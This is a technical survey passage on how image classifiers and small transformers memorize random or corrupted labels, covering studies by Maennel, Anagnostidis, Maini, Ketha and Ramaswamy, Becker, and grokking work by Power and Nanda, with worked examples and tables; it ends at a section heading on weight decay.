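Pondenkandath, Alberti and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Random Label Memorization for Unsupervised Pre-Training*, trained a network on random labels and reshuffled them at intervals. The network memorized each later set of labels much faster than the first. They also tried random labels for pre-training, which prepares a network for another task. A network that started from random weights recognized 35.0% of the actions in a collection of video clips. Pre-training on randomly labeled sports videos raised this to 40.2%, and pre-training on correctly labeled ones raised it to 69.8%.

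The gain from pre-training on random labels could simply come from larger weights. Training on cross-entropy enlarges the weights, which changes the effective learning rate on the next task. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) removed this effect by scaling each layer's weights back to their starting norm after pre-training.

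They pre-trained VGG16, a deep convolutional network, on 20,000 randomly labeled CIFAR-10 images. They then gave it a new output layer and trained it on 25,000 different CIFAR-10 images, with either true labels or new random ones. The result depended on the setup:

| Random classes in pre-training | Scale of starting weights | Epochs of pre-training | Later training, compared with a random start |
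|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.526 | 120 | Faster with both true and random labels |
| 50 | 0.612 | 80 | Slower with both true and random labels |

In both setups, pre-training lowered the final test accuracy on true labels, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Here "positive transfer" means only that the network fits its new training set faster.

Maennel and colleagues ran many more experiments across several architectures and settings, and faster training was much more common than slower training. The evidence is weaker for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. In one of their two large sets of ImageNet runs, only ResNet18 trained faster, and they had not rescaled that network because they saw no obvious way to do so without changing its predictions.

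### Why the first layer aligns with the data

A typical filter in the first layer takes a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colors, multiplies each of these 27 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Neighboring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so many of the 27 numbers are correlated. The covariance matrix of the patches shows how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. Its eigenvectors, also called principal components, are patterns whose strengths are uncorrelated across patches. The eigenvalue of each pattern is the variance of the patches along it.

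Suppose a patch has two pixels, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9. One principal component is (1, 1), where both pixels brighten together, and the other is (1, −1), where one brightens as the other darkens. The variances along these directions are 1.9 and 0.1.

The filters have a covariance matrix too, which describes how their weights vary from one filter to another. At the start of training it favors no direction. Maennel and colleagues proved that training on random labels aligns it with the covariance matrix of the data. They assume that the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ_x, that the labels are independent of the inputs, and that the distribution of starting weights has no preferred direction. If w is a randomly chosen first-layer weight vector after training, then

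$$\mathbb{E}[w] = 0, \qquad \Sigma_w = \mathbb{E}[w w^T] \text{ is aligned with } \Sigma_x$$

When the eigenvalues of Σ_x are all different, alignment means the two matrices have the same eigenvectors. The averages cover all possible training sets and starting weights, so a single network of finite width aligns only approximately.

The proof rests on symmetry, and the two-pixel patch is enough to show how it works:

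1. Swap the two pixels in every input. Both pixels have the same variance, so the swapped training set is exactly as likely as the original. The random labels have no connection to the inputs, so they can stay as they are.
2. Swap the two weights in every starting filter. The swapped filters are also as likely as the originals.
3. Train on the swapped inputs from the swapped filters. The first layer uses inputs and weights only through the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which is the same when both are swapped. The loss is therefore the same, every gradient step is a swapped copy of the original step, and training ends at swapped filters.
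4. A trained filter (w₁, w₂) is therefore as likely as (w₂, w₁), so w₁² and w₂² have the same average.

It follows that a filter's components along the two patterns are uncorrelated:

$$\mathbb{E}[(w_1 + w_2)(w_1 - w_2)] = \mathbb{E}[w_1^2] - \mathbb{E}[w_2^2] = 0$$

The patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are then also eigenvectors of the filters' covariance matrix. The full proof applies the same argument to every rotation and reflection that leaves the input distribution unchanged.

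The argument holds for any number of classes, any learning rate and any later layers. It can fail with real labels, because swapping the pixels while keeping the labels changes how the two are related. The argument also requires a training method that treats all directions alike. The optimizer Adam doesn't meet this condition, because it sets a separate step size for each weight, although Maennel and colleagues count it among the methods covered.

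### Alignment in networks trained on photographs

Maennel and colleagues found close alignment on CIFAR-10, with both random and true labels, even though photographs are not Gaussian and the patches a convolutional network uses overlap. They also collected the first-layer filters of 70 networks trained on random labels. Individual filters showed no obvious pattern, but the leading eigenvectors of the filters' covariance matrix looked like principal components of the image patches, or mixtures of two of them.

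True labels can produce the same alignment because a patch of nine pixels contains almost no information about what a photograph shows. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) measured how strongly the first-layer filters respond to each principal component. On CIFAR-10, the response profile for true labels had a correlation of 0.90 with the profile for random labels. Chowers and Weiss then relabeled the images, sorting them into ten classes by the strength of a single component. With these labels, which do depend on the patches, the correlation with the random-label profile fell to around zero.

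Alignment settles the directions but not how much weight the filters put on each. Maennel and colleagues observed that this weight usually rises with the variance of a component and then falls for the strongest ones. Chowers and Weiss derived a formula with this shape for a simple linear convolutional network. If λ_i² is the average squared strength of component i in the patches, η the learning rate and t the number of training steps, the typical weight on that component is proportional to

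$$\frac{1 - (1 - \eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i}$$

For weak components this is roughly ηtλ_i, which grows with λ_i, because gradient descent has not run long enough to use them fully. For strong components the power term is close to zero, leaving 1/λ_i, which shrinks as λ_i grows. With a suitable choice of t, the formula correlated at 0.9 or more with the profiles of ordinary deep networks.

Good accuracy doesn't depend on this alignment. When Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer at its random starting weights, deep networks still did about as well. The alignment seems to be a by-product of running gradient descent on photographs.

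### How much of the speed-up alignment explains

Maennel and colleagues tested whether alignment causes the faster training by keeping only the covariance of the learned filters. They pre-trained a small network with one convolutional layer on random labels, computed the covariance of its filters, and drew new filters from a Gaussian with that covariance. The new filters sped up later training as much as the pre-trained ones, to within measurement error. The benefit of this layer therefore can't come from stored labels, since the random draw would have destroyed them.

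For a network with three convolutional layers, they skipped pre-training and built the filters directly from the images. They used the 16 strongest principal components of the patches as filters for the first layer, computed that layer's outputs, took the principal components of those outputs for the next layer, and so on. These are the accuracies on the true labels of CIFAR-10 after 100 and 1,000 training steps:

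| Starting weights of the three layers | Training, 100 steps | Test, 100 steps | Training, 1,000 steps | Test, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31% | 31% | 58% | 53% |
| Strongest principal components | 41% | 40% | 68% | 56% |
| Weakest principal components | 15% | 15% | 47% | 44% |
| Pre-trained on random labels | 41% | 39% | 78% | 57% |

After 100 steps, the filters built from the images did as well as pre-training on random labels. After 1,000 steps, they were ten points behind on the training set, so pre-training must have contributed something else that helps a network fit its training data. It made almost no difference to test accuracy.

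### Why pre-training sometimes slows a network down

Alignment should help in every setup, so it doesn't explain why some runs were slower. Maennel and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the later layers, where units specialize during pre-training and respond to fewer and fewer images. In the setup with 50 random classes, activity in these layers dropped abruptly when the new task began and stayed low.

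The network's units are ReLUs. If one outputs zero for every training image, its incoming weights get no gradient, so training on those images can't directly revive it. This leaves fewer working units for the new task. Widening the layer before the output from 64 to 1,024 units reduced a similar slowdown in a smaller network. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because wider networks often train faster anyway.

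### Random labels with data augmentation

Maennel and colleagues left out data augmentation because it gives the network a weak form of supervision. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022), Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues added augmentation to see what difference that supervision makes. They examined the hidden layers, whereas Zhang and colleagues, who had already fitted random labels to augmented images in 2016, reported only the accuracy of the outputs.

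Their network has an encoder, usually ResNet18 without its final layer, that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a projector with one hidden layer that turns the embedding into an answer. They trained both parts together on random labels. At each step they randomly cropped, flipped or recolored the images, and they also blended pairs of images along with their labels. Fitting the labels took far longer than without augmentation. The loss hardly moved for about 3,000 epochs, then fell quickly.

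After training, they set the projector aside and probed the embeddings with the nearest-neighbor method. For each test image, the probe finds the 20 training images with the most similar embeddings and predicts the most common true label among them. The true labels come in only at this stage. The probe's accuracy therefore depends on whether the encoder places images of the same kind close together:

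| What the encoder trained on | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 40.6% | 16.6% | 4.6% |
| Random labels | 12.4% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Random labels, augmented images | 76.2% | 42.7% | 33.4% |
| True labels | 83.6% | 50.5% | 38.3% |
| True labels, augmented images | 91.3% | 68.2% | 46.6% |

All the trained networks fitted their training labels perfectly. Training on random labels without augmentation made the embeddings much worse than those of an untrained encoder. Random labels with augmentation gave embeddings nearly as good as those from true labels without augmentation. Anagnostidis and colleagues call this last result benign memorization, which they define as fitting all the random labels while raising the probe's accuracy above what it achieves on an untrained encoder.

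The nearest-neighbor probe can miss information that a different probe would find. On CIFAR-10 embeddings from an encoder trained on random labels without augmentation, a linear classifier reached 29.8% accuracy, compared with 12.4% for the nearest-neighbor probe. That is still below the 43.8% the linear classifier reached with an untrained encoder.

### What augmentation tells the network

Augmentation attaches the same random label to many versions of an image. The network can learn that cropping, flipping or recoloring an image should not change its label. People chose those alterations because they leave a cat looking like a cat, so the training data reflects human knowledge about images even when the labels are random.

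Anagnostidis and colleagues separate this information from the labels in the loss. They trained with squared error, which for one image is the average squared distance between the label y and the outputs f₁ to f_B for its B altered versions. With f̄ as the average output, this equals

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{a=1}^{B}\lVert f_a - y\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{2B^2}\sum_{a,b=1}^{B}\lVert f_a - f_b\rVert^2 + \lVert y - \bar f\rVert^2$$

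Suppose a network outputs 0.2 and 0.8 for two versions of a picture whose label is 1. The mean squared error is (0.64 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.34, of which 0.09 comes from the difference between the outputs and 0.25 from the distance between their average and the label. The 0.09 would be the same for any label. Reducing it makes the network less sensitive to the alterations, which is also an aim of many methods for learning from images without labels.

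Giving similar images the same label is not enough, however. In another test, Anagnostidis and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and replaced the altered versions of each with 50 different photographs of the same true class. With random labels, the probe reached only 12.4%, compared with 54.7% when they altered the same 1,000 images in the ordinary way. They explain that the network has enough capacity to memorize 50,000 separate photographs without learning what those in each group have in common, whereas ordinary augmentation supplies a practically unlimited number of versions, too many to memorize individually.

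To check this, they varied the number of fixed versions per image from 1 to 4,096. When each version had its own random label, the network could not fit them all within 5,000 epochs once there were enough. When all versions of an image shared a label, the probe's accuracy rose with the number of versions and then leveled off.

### Arbitrary answers on top of a general description

A lookup table can give arbitrary answers even if the way it represents its inputs isn't arbitrary. The 15-unit table for addition modulo 5 did not respond to new pairs at all, but the augmented networks' encoder places a new picture of a ship near other ships. Only the later step from embedding to answer, mostly in the projector, is arbitrary. So a network can learn something that applies to new images even though its answers to them are no better than guesses.

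Networks trained on different sets of random labels can even learn similar general descriptions of images. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, compared the weights of VGG networks trained on small versions of the ImageNet photographs, augmented with flips and small shifts. They measured similarity on a scale from 0, the level expected by chance, to 1, roughly the highest they could measure. Networks trained on true labels scored only about 0.2 when compared with networks trained on random labels. Networks trained on two different sets of random labels were very similar to each other up to the fifth layer. The networks that Gu and Tresp compared may likewise have made different predictions for new images while describing them in similar ways, although Guth and Ménard did not test this.

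Networks still learn a different description of images from random labels than from true labels. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that the inner layers of a perceptron had a low rank after training on true labels and a much higher rank after training on random labels. A layer with low rank passes on only a few independent combinations of its inputs, which is enough when many images have the same label because they share features.

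Training on true labels can also produce features that make random labels easy to fit. Becker and colleagues also attached their extra output layer to a classifier trained on the true labels of ImageNet, this time with random labels drawn from 100,000 possibilities. The layer learned to predict about 70% of the random labels. It is very large and could store much of this information itself, but it failed when they trained it on the hidden layer of an untrained network. Its success depended on features that the classifier had learned from the true labels and that still distinguished individual photographs within a class.

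## Where memorization sits inside a network

A network that has fitted random labels must hold information about them in its weights. Researchers have tried to locate it by switching off parts of trained networks, resetting some weights to their values from earlier in training, and training probes to predict labels from hidden activity. A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about the labels, though the network may not use it. Switching off a unit tests whether the network's answers depend on that unit, without showing what the unit stores.

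### Switching off hidden units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, expected memorization to use more of a network's capacity than learning a pattern does, so that damage anywhere in the network would be more likely to spoil some answers. They trained a perceptron on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each with several levels of label corruption. They then set the outputs of more and more hidden units to zero, in ten random orders, and recorded the training accuracy. (In the convolutional networks, a "unit" was all the outputs of one filter.)

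Networks trained on corrupted labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels, although more corruption did not always make accuracy fall faster. Adding random noise to all the units at once had a similar effect in the two smaller networks.

The difference also appeared in networks trained only on true labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that generalized best were more robust to losing units than the five that generalized worst. In another set of 192 networks, this robustness had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

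The results depend partly on how one switches a unit off. The main experiments all set the unit's output to zero, but fixing it at its average did more damage. A network can also withstand the loss of units if it has copies of them. Perceptrons trained on random labels with dropout lost little accuracy until the share of missing units passed the dropout rate. Beyond that point, they did much worse than perceptrons trained on true labels.

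More basically, the test measures how many units each answer depends on, not whether the answer comes from a rule. In both the 15-answer table and the rule for addition modulo 5, each answer depends on exactly one unit. If a random share f of the units is turned off, the same share of answers becomes guesses among five options, so both networks have an average accuracy of 1 − 0.8f and the test can't distinguish them. In trained networks, accuracy on true labels may fall less than accuracy on random labels when units are turned off, because many overlapping features support each true label.

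Overall accuracy can also hide damage to particular classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed single units from an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of places. Removing one unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms. These are the worst-hit classes, so they exaggerate the typical effect, but they match what the unit responds to, so the drops are unlikely to be chance. A network that generalizes can therefore depend heavily on one unit for some of its answers.

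### Evidence for the later layers

In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) looked for the layers where a network begins to group images by their random labels. They trained several convolutional networks on partly shuffled labels, with VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 as their main example.

At each layer, the hidden activity for one image is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The images of a class form a cloud of points. If the clouds are small, flat and far apart in direction, a later layer can separate them easily. The researchers measured this with the manifold capacity

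$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N}$$

where P is the number of clouds and N is the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary can still separate them for about half of all ways of dividing the clouds into two groups. They used 50 images per class. A flat boundary can handle about two unrelated points per dimension, so if the images in a cloud have nothing in common, the capacity is about 2/50 = 0.04.

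They grouped the mislabeled training images twice, once by their random labels and once by their true ones. At the epoch with the best test accuracy, the true grouping became clearer from layer to layer, much as it did for test images, even though the network was training on the random labels. The clarity score for the random grouping stayed near 0.04. By the end of training, the random grouping had become much clearer in the last layers and the true grouping less clear, while the early layers had hardly changed.

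If memorization happens in the last layers, undoing their late training should restore generalization. Stephenson and colleagues took a VGG-16 trained for 1,000 epochs and reset one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier epoch. Resetting only the last convolutional layer, with the three layers after it left unchanged, gave more than 90% of the test accuracy that early stopping would have given.

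### Evidence for a few units in many layers

Maini, Mozer and colleagues disputed this in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023). They mislabeled 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They trained two ResNets and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them in each layer.

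They first compared the gradients from correctly labeled and mislabeled images. In every layer, the mislabeled tenth of the data contributed about as much to the gradient as the other nine tenths, in nearly the opposite direction, so no layer stood out. This is weak evidence about where memorization happens, because the total gradient was much smaller than either part. Two gradients that almost cancel must be about equal in size and nearly opposite in direction, wherever the network stores its labels.

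Rewinding layers to their weights from an earlier epoch gave more direct evidence. Rewinding the final layers had little effect on accuracy on the mislabeled images, even when the network at that epoch had not yet learned those images. The layers that mattered most differed between architectures but were similar for correctly labeled and mislabeled images.

Maini and colleagues also reset one layer of a ResNet-9 to its starting weights and retrained that layer on correctly labeled images only, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels. The retrained layer had not been trained on those images since its reset, so the other layers must have held enough information to produce the wrong labels. Failure to recover those labels would prove less, because retraining could have reached a different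 solution. For one layer of an MNIST network, for example, accuracy on the mislabeled images rose above 70% during retraining and then ended below 10%.

They then looked for the individual units behind each answer by repeatedly switching off the unit that seemed most important to it, while trying to preserve the network's answers on other images. They did this for 1,000 correctly labeled and 1,000 mislabeled CIFAR-10 images. On average, they had to switch off 5.1 units to change the answer for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one. The units were scattered over similar layers for both kinds of image.

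This shows that an answer depends on a few units, but not that they store it. Removing units can easily overturn an answer with a small margin, whatever those units do. A few units can also matter for real patterns. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the ten most informative units for a class cut accuracy on new images of that class by more than 40%.

### Assigning memorization to chosen units

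Maini and colleagues also devised a training method, example-tied dropout, that confines memorization to units chosen in advance. Some units are always active. Each training image also gets its own small set of extra units from the remaining ones, which are active only when the network trains on that image. After training, the researchers switched off all the extra units:

| Dataset | Correctly labeled: before, after | Mislabeled: before, after | Test: before, after |
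|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9%, 90.8% | 99.3%, 3.1% | 79.3%, 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100%, 99.2% | 100%, 0.1% | 99.0%, 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.9%, 95.8% | 99.6%, 1.4% | 89.5%, 89.6% |

The 3.1% for CIFAR-10 is close to what we would expect without memorization. A network that gets 82.7% of images right and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other nine classes would match 1.9% of the wrong labels by chance. The network also stopped classifying some images that kept their original labels correctly. Many of these were ambiguous or unusual, and some had been mislabeled in the original dataset.

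Removing the extra units erased the memorized labels and slightly improved test accuracy, which is strong evidence that the network used those units for memorization. But the training method created this separation, and ordinary dropout with a comparable share of active units still left 99.5% accuracy on the mislabeled images. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary networks keep memorized labels separate from what they learn about the rest of the data.

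### Why the two accounts can disagree

Stephenson and colleagues measured where in the network random groupings of images become easy to separate. This can happen in a late layer even if the separation depends on small differences between images that earlier layers have preserved or amplified.

They also measured the effect of rewinding differently, counting correct answers on new images, while Maini and colleagues counted wrong labels that the network still reproduced on its training images. Rewinding a layer could restore many correct answers on new images without erasing all the memorized labels.

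Redundancy further complicates the comparison. Maini and colleagues reset one layer or block of layers at a time. If the last three layers all hold information about a label, resetting any one of them may leave enough in the other two to predict it. Their results rule out the idea that the last layer alone is indispensable, but the last few layers together could still hold most of the memorized information.

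The networks and data differed too, and memorization may not occur in the same layers in every network. Anagnostidis and colleagues trained networks on augmented images and found that they fitted random labels only in the very last layers. That agrees with Stephenson and colleagues' finding, but augmentation forces the earlier layers to treat altered versions of an image alike, which ordinary training doesn't.

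### Reading correct answers from a network that memorized wrong ones

If some layers of a network still group images by their true classes, a probe might classify new images better than the network does. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) built such a probe in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, using only the corrupted labels the network was trained on.

The probe, called the Minimum Angle Subspace Classifier, works on one layer at a time. For each class, it collects the layer's activity for all training images with that label, right or wrong. The principal components that account for 99% of the variation form a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. For a new image with activity x, the probe projects x onto each class's subspace and picks the class with the smallest angle between x and its projection:

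$$\cos\theta_k = \frac{\lVert P_k x\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

Here P_k x is the projection of x onto the subspace of class k. Suppose x is (3, 4, 0), class A's subspace is the first axis and class B's is the second. The cosines are 3/5 and 4/5, which give angles of about 53 and 37 degrees, so the probe picks B.

Ketha and Ramaswamy corrupted labels as Zhang and colleagues had, so with ten classes, 80% corruption makes 72% of the labels wrong. At that level, a perceptron trained on MNIST got 34% of test digits right, while the probe got over 80% from its later layers. For a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the clothing pictures, the figures were 25% and about 75%. This table gives the probe's relative gain over each network's own test accuracy, using the layer where the probe did best:

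| Network and data | 40% corruption | 80% corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 32% | 160% |
| Convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 34% | 189% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 53% | 45% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 119% |

At 40% corruption, the probe also recovered the true labels of over 90% of the MNIST training digits from a middle layer, although only about 64% of the labels it used were correct.

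The probe can do this because the corrupted labels still contain a pattern. At 80% corruption, about 28% of the digits labeled 3 are 3s, while every other digit makes up only about 8% of the group. The subspace for the label 3 can still reflect what 3s have in common. Fitting each wrong label separately would lose this advantage.

### How much the network contributes

The images and labels might be enough for the probe to succeed, so its success doesn't prove that the network learned the true classes. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) tested this in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* by applying the probe to untrained networks. The probe did better on trained networks at lower levels of label corruption, but at 80% it did better on untrained perceptrons than on trained ones, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

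This changes how to interpret the most striking MNIST result. The trained perceptron still held the information the probe needed, but training had not put it there and had made it somewhat less accessible to this probe.

The same caution applies to a test with completely random labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained a network on random labels and then gave the probe the true ones. The probe reached 95% test accuracy on MNIST. The information was clearly present, but handwritten digits are easy to classify from their pixels, and the kernel method that Zhang and colleagues used had an error of only 1.2%.

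A simpler probe gives better evidence that training contributes something. It represents each class by a single vector, the main direction of the layer's activity for images with that label, and assigns an image to the class whose vector has the largest projection of the image's activity. With this probe, the best layer of a trained network beat the best layer of an untrained one in all but one comparison at 20% to 80% label corruption. The exception was AlexNet at 80% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

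How one fits a probe also matters. Ketha and Ramaswamy also trained an ordinary linear classifier on the hidden activity by minimizing cross-entropy on the corrupted labels. In many layers it did worse than the other two probes, and in most networks the classifier's accuracy in at least one layer fell along with the network's own test accuracy. They suggest that minimizing the loss pushes a classifier to fit the wrong labels, whereas the class vectors only summarize the activity.

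### Editing the last layer

A probe can find information that the rest of the network cannot use. The simpler probe avoids this problem in the last hidden layer because it computes its scores the same way the network's output layer does, as weighted sums of the activity. Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced the output weights with the class vectors and set the biases, the constants added to each logit, to zero. The edited network then gives the same answers as the probe.

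In most of the networks, this improved test accuracy without further training. ResNet-18 was the main exception. None of the probes showed better generalization in its later layers than the network already had, so there was nothing to transfer. In another test, the researchers made the edit at epoch 40 and then resumed training on the corrupted labels, and much of the gain often disappeared.

After the edit, the networks that the researchers checked also largely stopped reproducing the wrong labels in the training set. Their accuracy, measured against the partly corrupted training labels, fell to roughly the share of those labels that were correct, which would be about 28% at 80% corruption.

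That doesn't mean the edit removed them from the network. In many cases, the angle-based probe could still predict nearly all the corrupted training labels from the later layers. The same hidden activity can therefore support either set of answers, and the output weights determine which one the network gives. (Another kind of editing, which researchers have tried on language models, selects weights by loss curvature.)

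### Random labels read from a network trained on true ones

Becker and colleagues instead studied how much detail about individual images a network keeps when all its labels are correct. They added an extra output layer, called a random-label prediction head, to a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet images, and this head could recover about 70% of the random labels. The random labels did not affect the transformer's own weights, so the result doesn't mean that the transformer stored those labels.

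Becker and colleagues also saved the transformer after each epoch, froze each saved version, and trained a new head on it, using the same starting weights and the same random labels each time. Heads trained on early versions did poorly, as the head on the untrained network had, even though they had as many weights (about 77 million) and as much training as the heads trained on later versions.

They also attached a linear probe after each of the transformer's 12 blocks. The probes' accuracy was close to zero after the first block and rose with depth. The first block's output still contains a lot of detail about each photograph, but not in a form that a linear probe can use. A probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the information is absent.

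### Suppressing detail about individual images

To test whether the network needs this detail, Becker and colleagues added a penalty to the transformer's loss for features that let the head predict the random labels. With a strong enough penalty, the head did no better than guessing. On ImageNet, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose by 1.5%, to 68.5%. Reshuffling the random labels every epoch, so that the head could not learn them, removed the benefit.

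On CIFAR-100, the penalty left a convolutional network's training accuracy unchanged but lowered its test accuracy. A vision transformer gave the same result, which suggests that the dataset matters more than the architecture. Becker and colleagues think the amount of data per class explains the drop. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, while ImageNet has almost 1,300 on average. If a class contains only a few examples of an unusual kind, details of those examples may be the best guide for classifying similar new images.

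They tested this by training on smaller parts of ImageNet. The penalty improved test accuracy only when they kept a large fraction of the data, even though the head could predict more random labels when the network was trained on less data. On a version of ImageNet with very few images in some classes, the penalty prevented the network from recognizing those classes. But when the researchers added wrong labels to the training set, the penalty improved test accuracy substantially.

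These experiments show that the detail is present and that suppressing it changed how well the networks classified new images. The detail can also move to other blocks. When the penalty applied only to the last block, heads attached to blocks 2 to 6 became better at predicting random labels. Applying the penalty to all 12 blocks prevented this shift, but test accuracy no longer improved.

### The rank of the weights

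Another approach examines the weights instead of what individual units respond to. The singular values of a layer's weight matrix measure how strongly the layer passes on different independent combinations of its inputs. The matrix's rank is the number of singular values above zero.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis by David Yunis, tracks these values during training and uses them to connect memorization with other behavior, such as the effects of regularization. It finds that the inner layers have higher rank when the network is trained on random labels.

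Rank summarizes the whole matrix, so it doesn't identify any stored label or show which directions the network needs for a particular answer. It can also be the same whether a network stores a table or computes a rule. In the handwritten networks for addition modulo 5, the output weights of the rule and of the 25-answer table both have rank 5, because each network must be able to raise any of the five logits separately.

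## Modular arithmetic: a lookup solution and a rule read from the weights

The experiments on image classifiers are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows what a rule for recognizing ships should look like in a network's weights. For modular arithmetic, researchers know the exact rule and have worked out how some trained networks compute it. A network can fit the training set with or without the rule. Researchers can therefore watch a single network replace memorized answers with the rule while its training loss hardly moves.

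### Generalization long after the fit

Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations such as addition and division modulo 97. (A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in its input.) Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not indicate that 4 comes after 3.

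Power and colleagues' best-known network trained on half of the table for division and fitted that half in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalizing until about step 100,000, and it approached perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000. They call this delayed generalization grokking. Anyone who tested the network at step 10,000 would have concluded that it had only memorized its examples, and could not have predicted from its training accuracy that it would later generalize.

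The delay depends on how much of the table the network is trained on. In the task of combining rearrangements of five objects, when the training set covered 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With larger training sets, training and held-out accuracy tended to rise together. Training may not find an exact rule even when one exists. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalized within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

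### Adding numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a one-layer transformer computes after grokking. They trained it on addition modulo 113 with weight decay, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It fitted these pairs early and generalized after about 10,000 epochs.

The network represents each number as an angle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and because a full turn returns to the same point, the resulting angle represents the remainder. With a modulus of 5, as in the handwritten networks, each step is 72 degrees. The number 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. Their sum is 504 degrees, or one full turn plus 144, which is the angle for 2.

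The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle itself, so it needs three steps:

1. Look up the cosine and sine for each input. For 3 they are −0.809 and −0.588, and for 4 they are 0.309 and −0.951.
2. Combine them with the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. This gives −0.809 and 0.588, the cosine and sine of 144 degrees.
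3. For each possible answer c, compute the cosine of the angle between the sum and c, and use it as the logit.

For 3 + 4, the logits for the answers 0 to 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81. The right answer, 2, has the highest logit because its angle matches exactly.

With 113 numbers, one circle is not enough. If the network places neighboring numbers 14 steps apart on the circle, an answer that is wrong by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the right one. So the network uses several circles with different spacings and adds up the results:

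$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

Here k is the spacing, which Nanda and colleagues call a key frequency, and α_k is the weight on that circle. At k = 35, an answer that is off by 8 has a cosine of −0.990. If all five circles have a weight of 1, the right answer scores 5 and this wrong one scores about 1.4.

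The evidence for this account is unusually complete. The formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million logits, one for each possible answer to each pair. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely follow a simple function of a single frequency. In the strongest test, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation. When they kept only the key frequencies in the logits, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess. Four other networks with the same architecture used the same algorithm with different frequencies.

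### Restricted and excluded loss

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They used two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in performance. Restricted loss is the network's loss computed from only the part of the logits that follows the rule at the key frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples with the key frequencies removed, so it shows how well the network could still reproduce the training answers without the rule. Memorized answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing the five key ones should do little damage.

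Made-up numbers for five possible answers show why training loss can miss the change. Suppose the rule raises the logit of the right answer on every pair, while memorization raises it on training pairs but raises a wrong answer on new ones. The two contributions add up to 10 throughout:

| Rule | Memorization | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
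| 2 | 8 | 0.00018 | 0.0013 | 0.43 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.00018 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.00018 | 0.43 | 0.0013 | 0.0035 |

The training loss depends only on the total, so it stays the same as the rule replaces memorization. In the middle row, the rule alone would already do well on new pairs, but the memorized part still interferes.

The real network went through similar stages. It memorized until epoch 1,400, and excluded loss fell along with training loss while restricted loss stayed high. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, training loss and test loss were both flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was building the rule and increasingly relying on it for answers it already got right. Test loss dropped suddenly only in the last stage, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the network removed most of what it had memorized and the size of its weights fell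 sharply.

These measures are limited because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that tries every frequency, so it doesn't require knowing which ones the final network uses, but it still requires knowing that the rule consists of waves. They also had no way to predict when grokking would happen.

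### Why weight decay favors the rule

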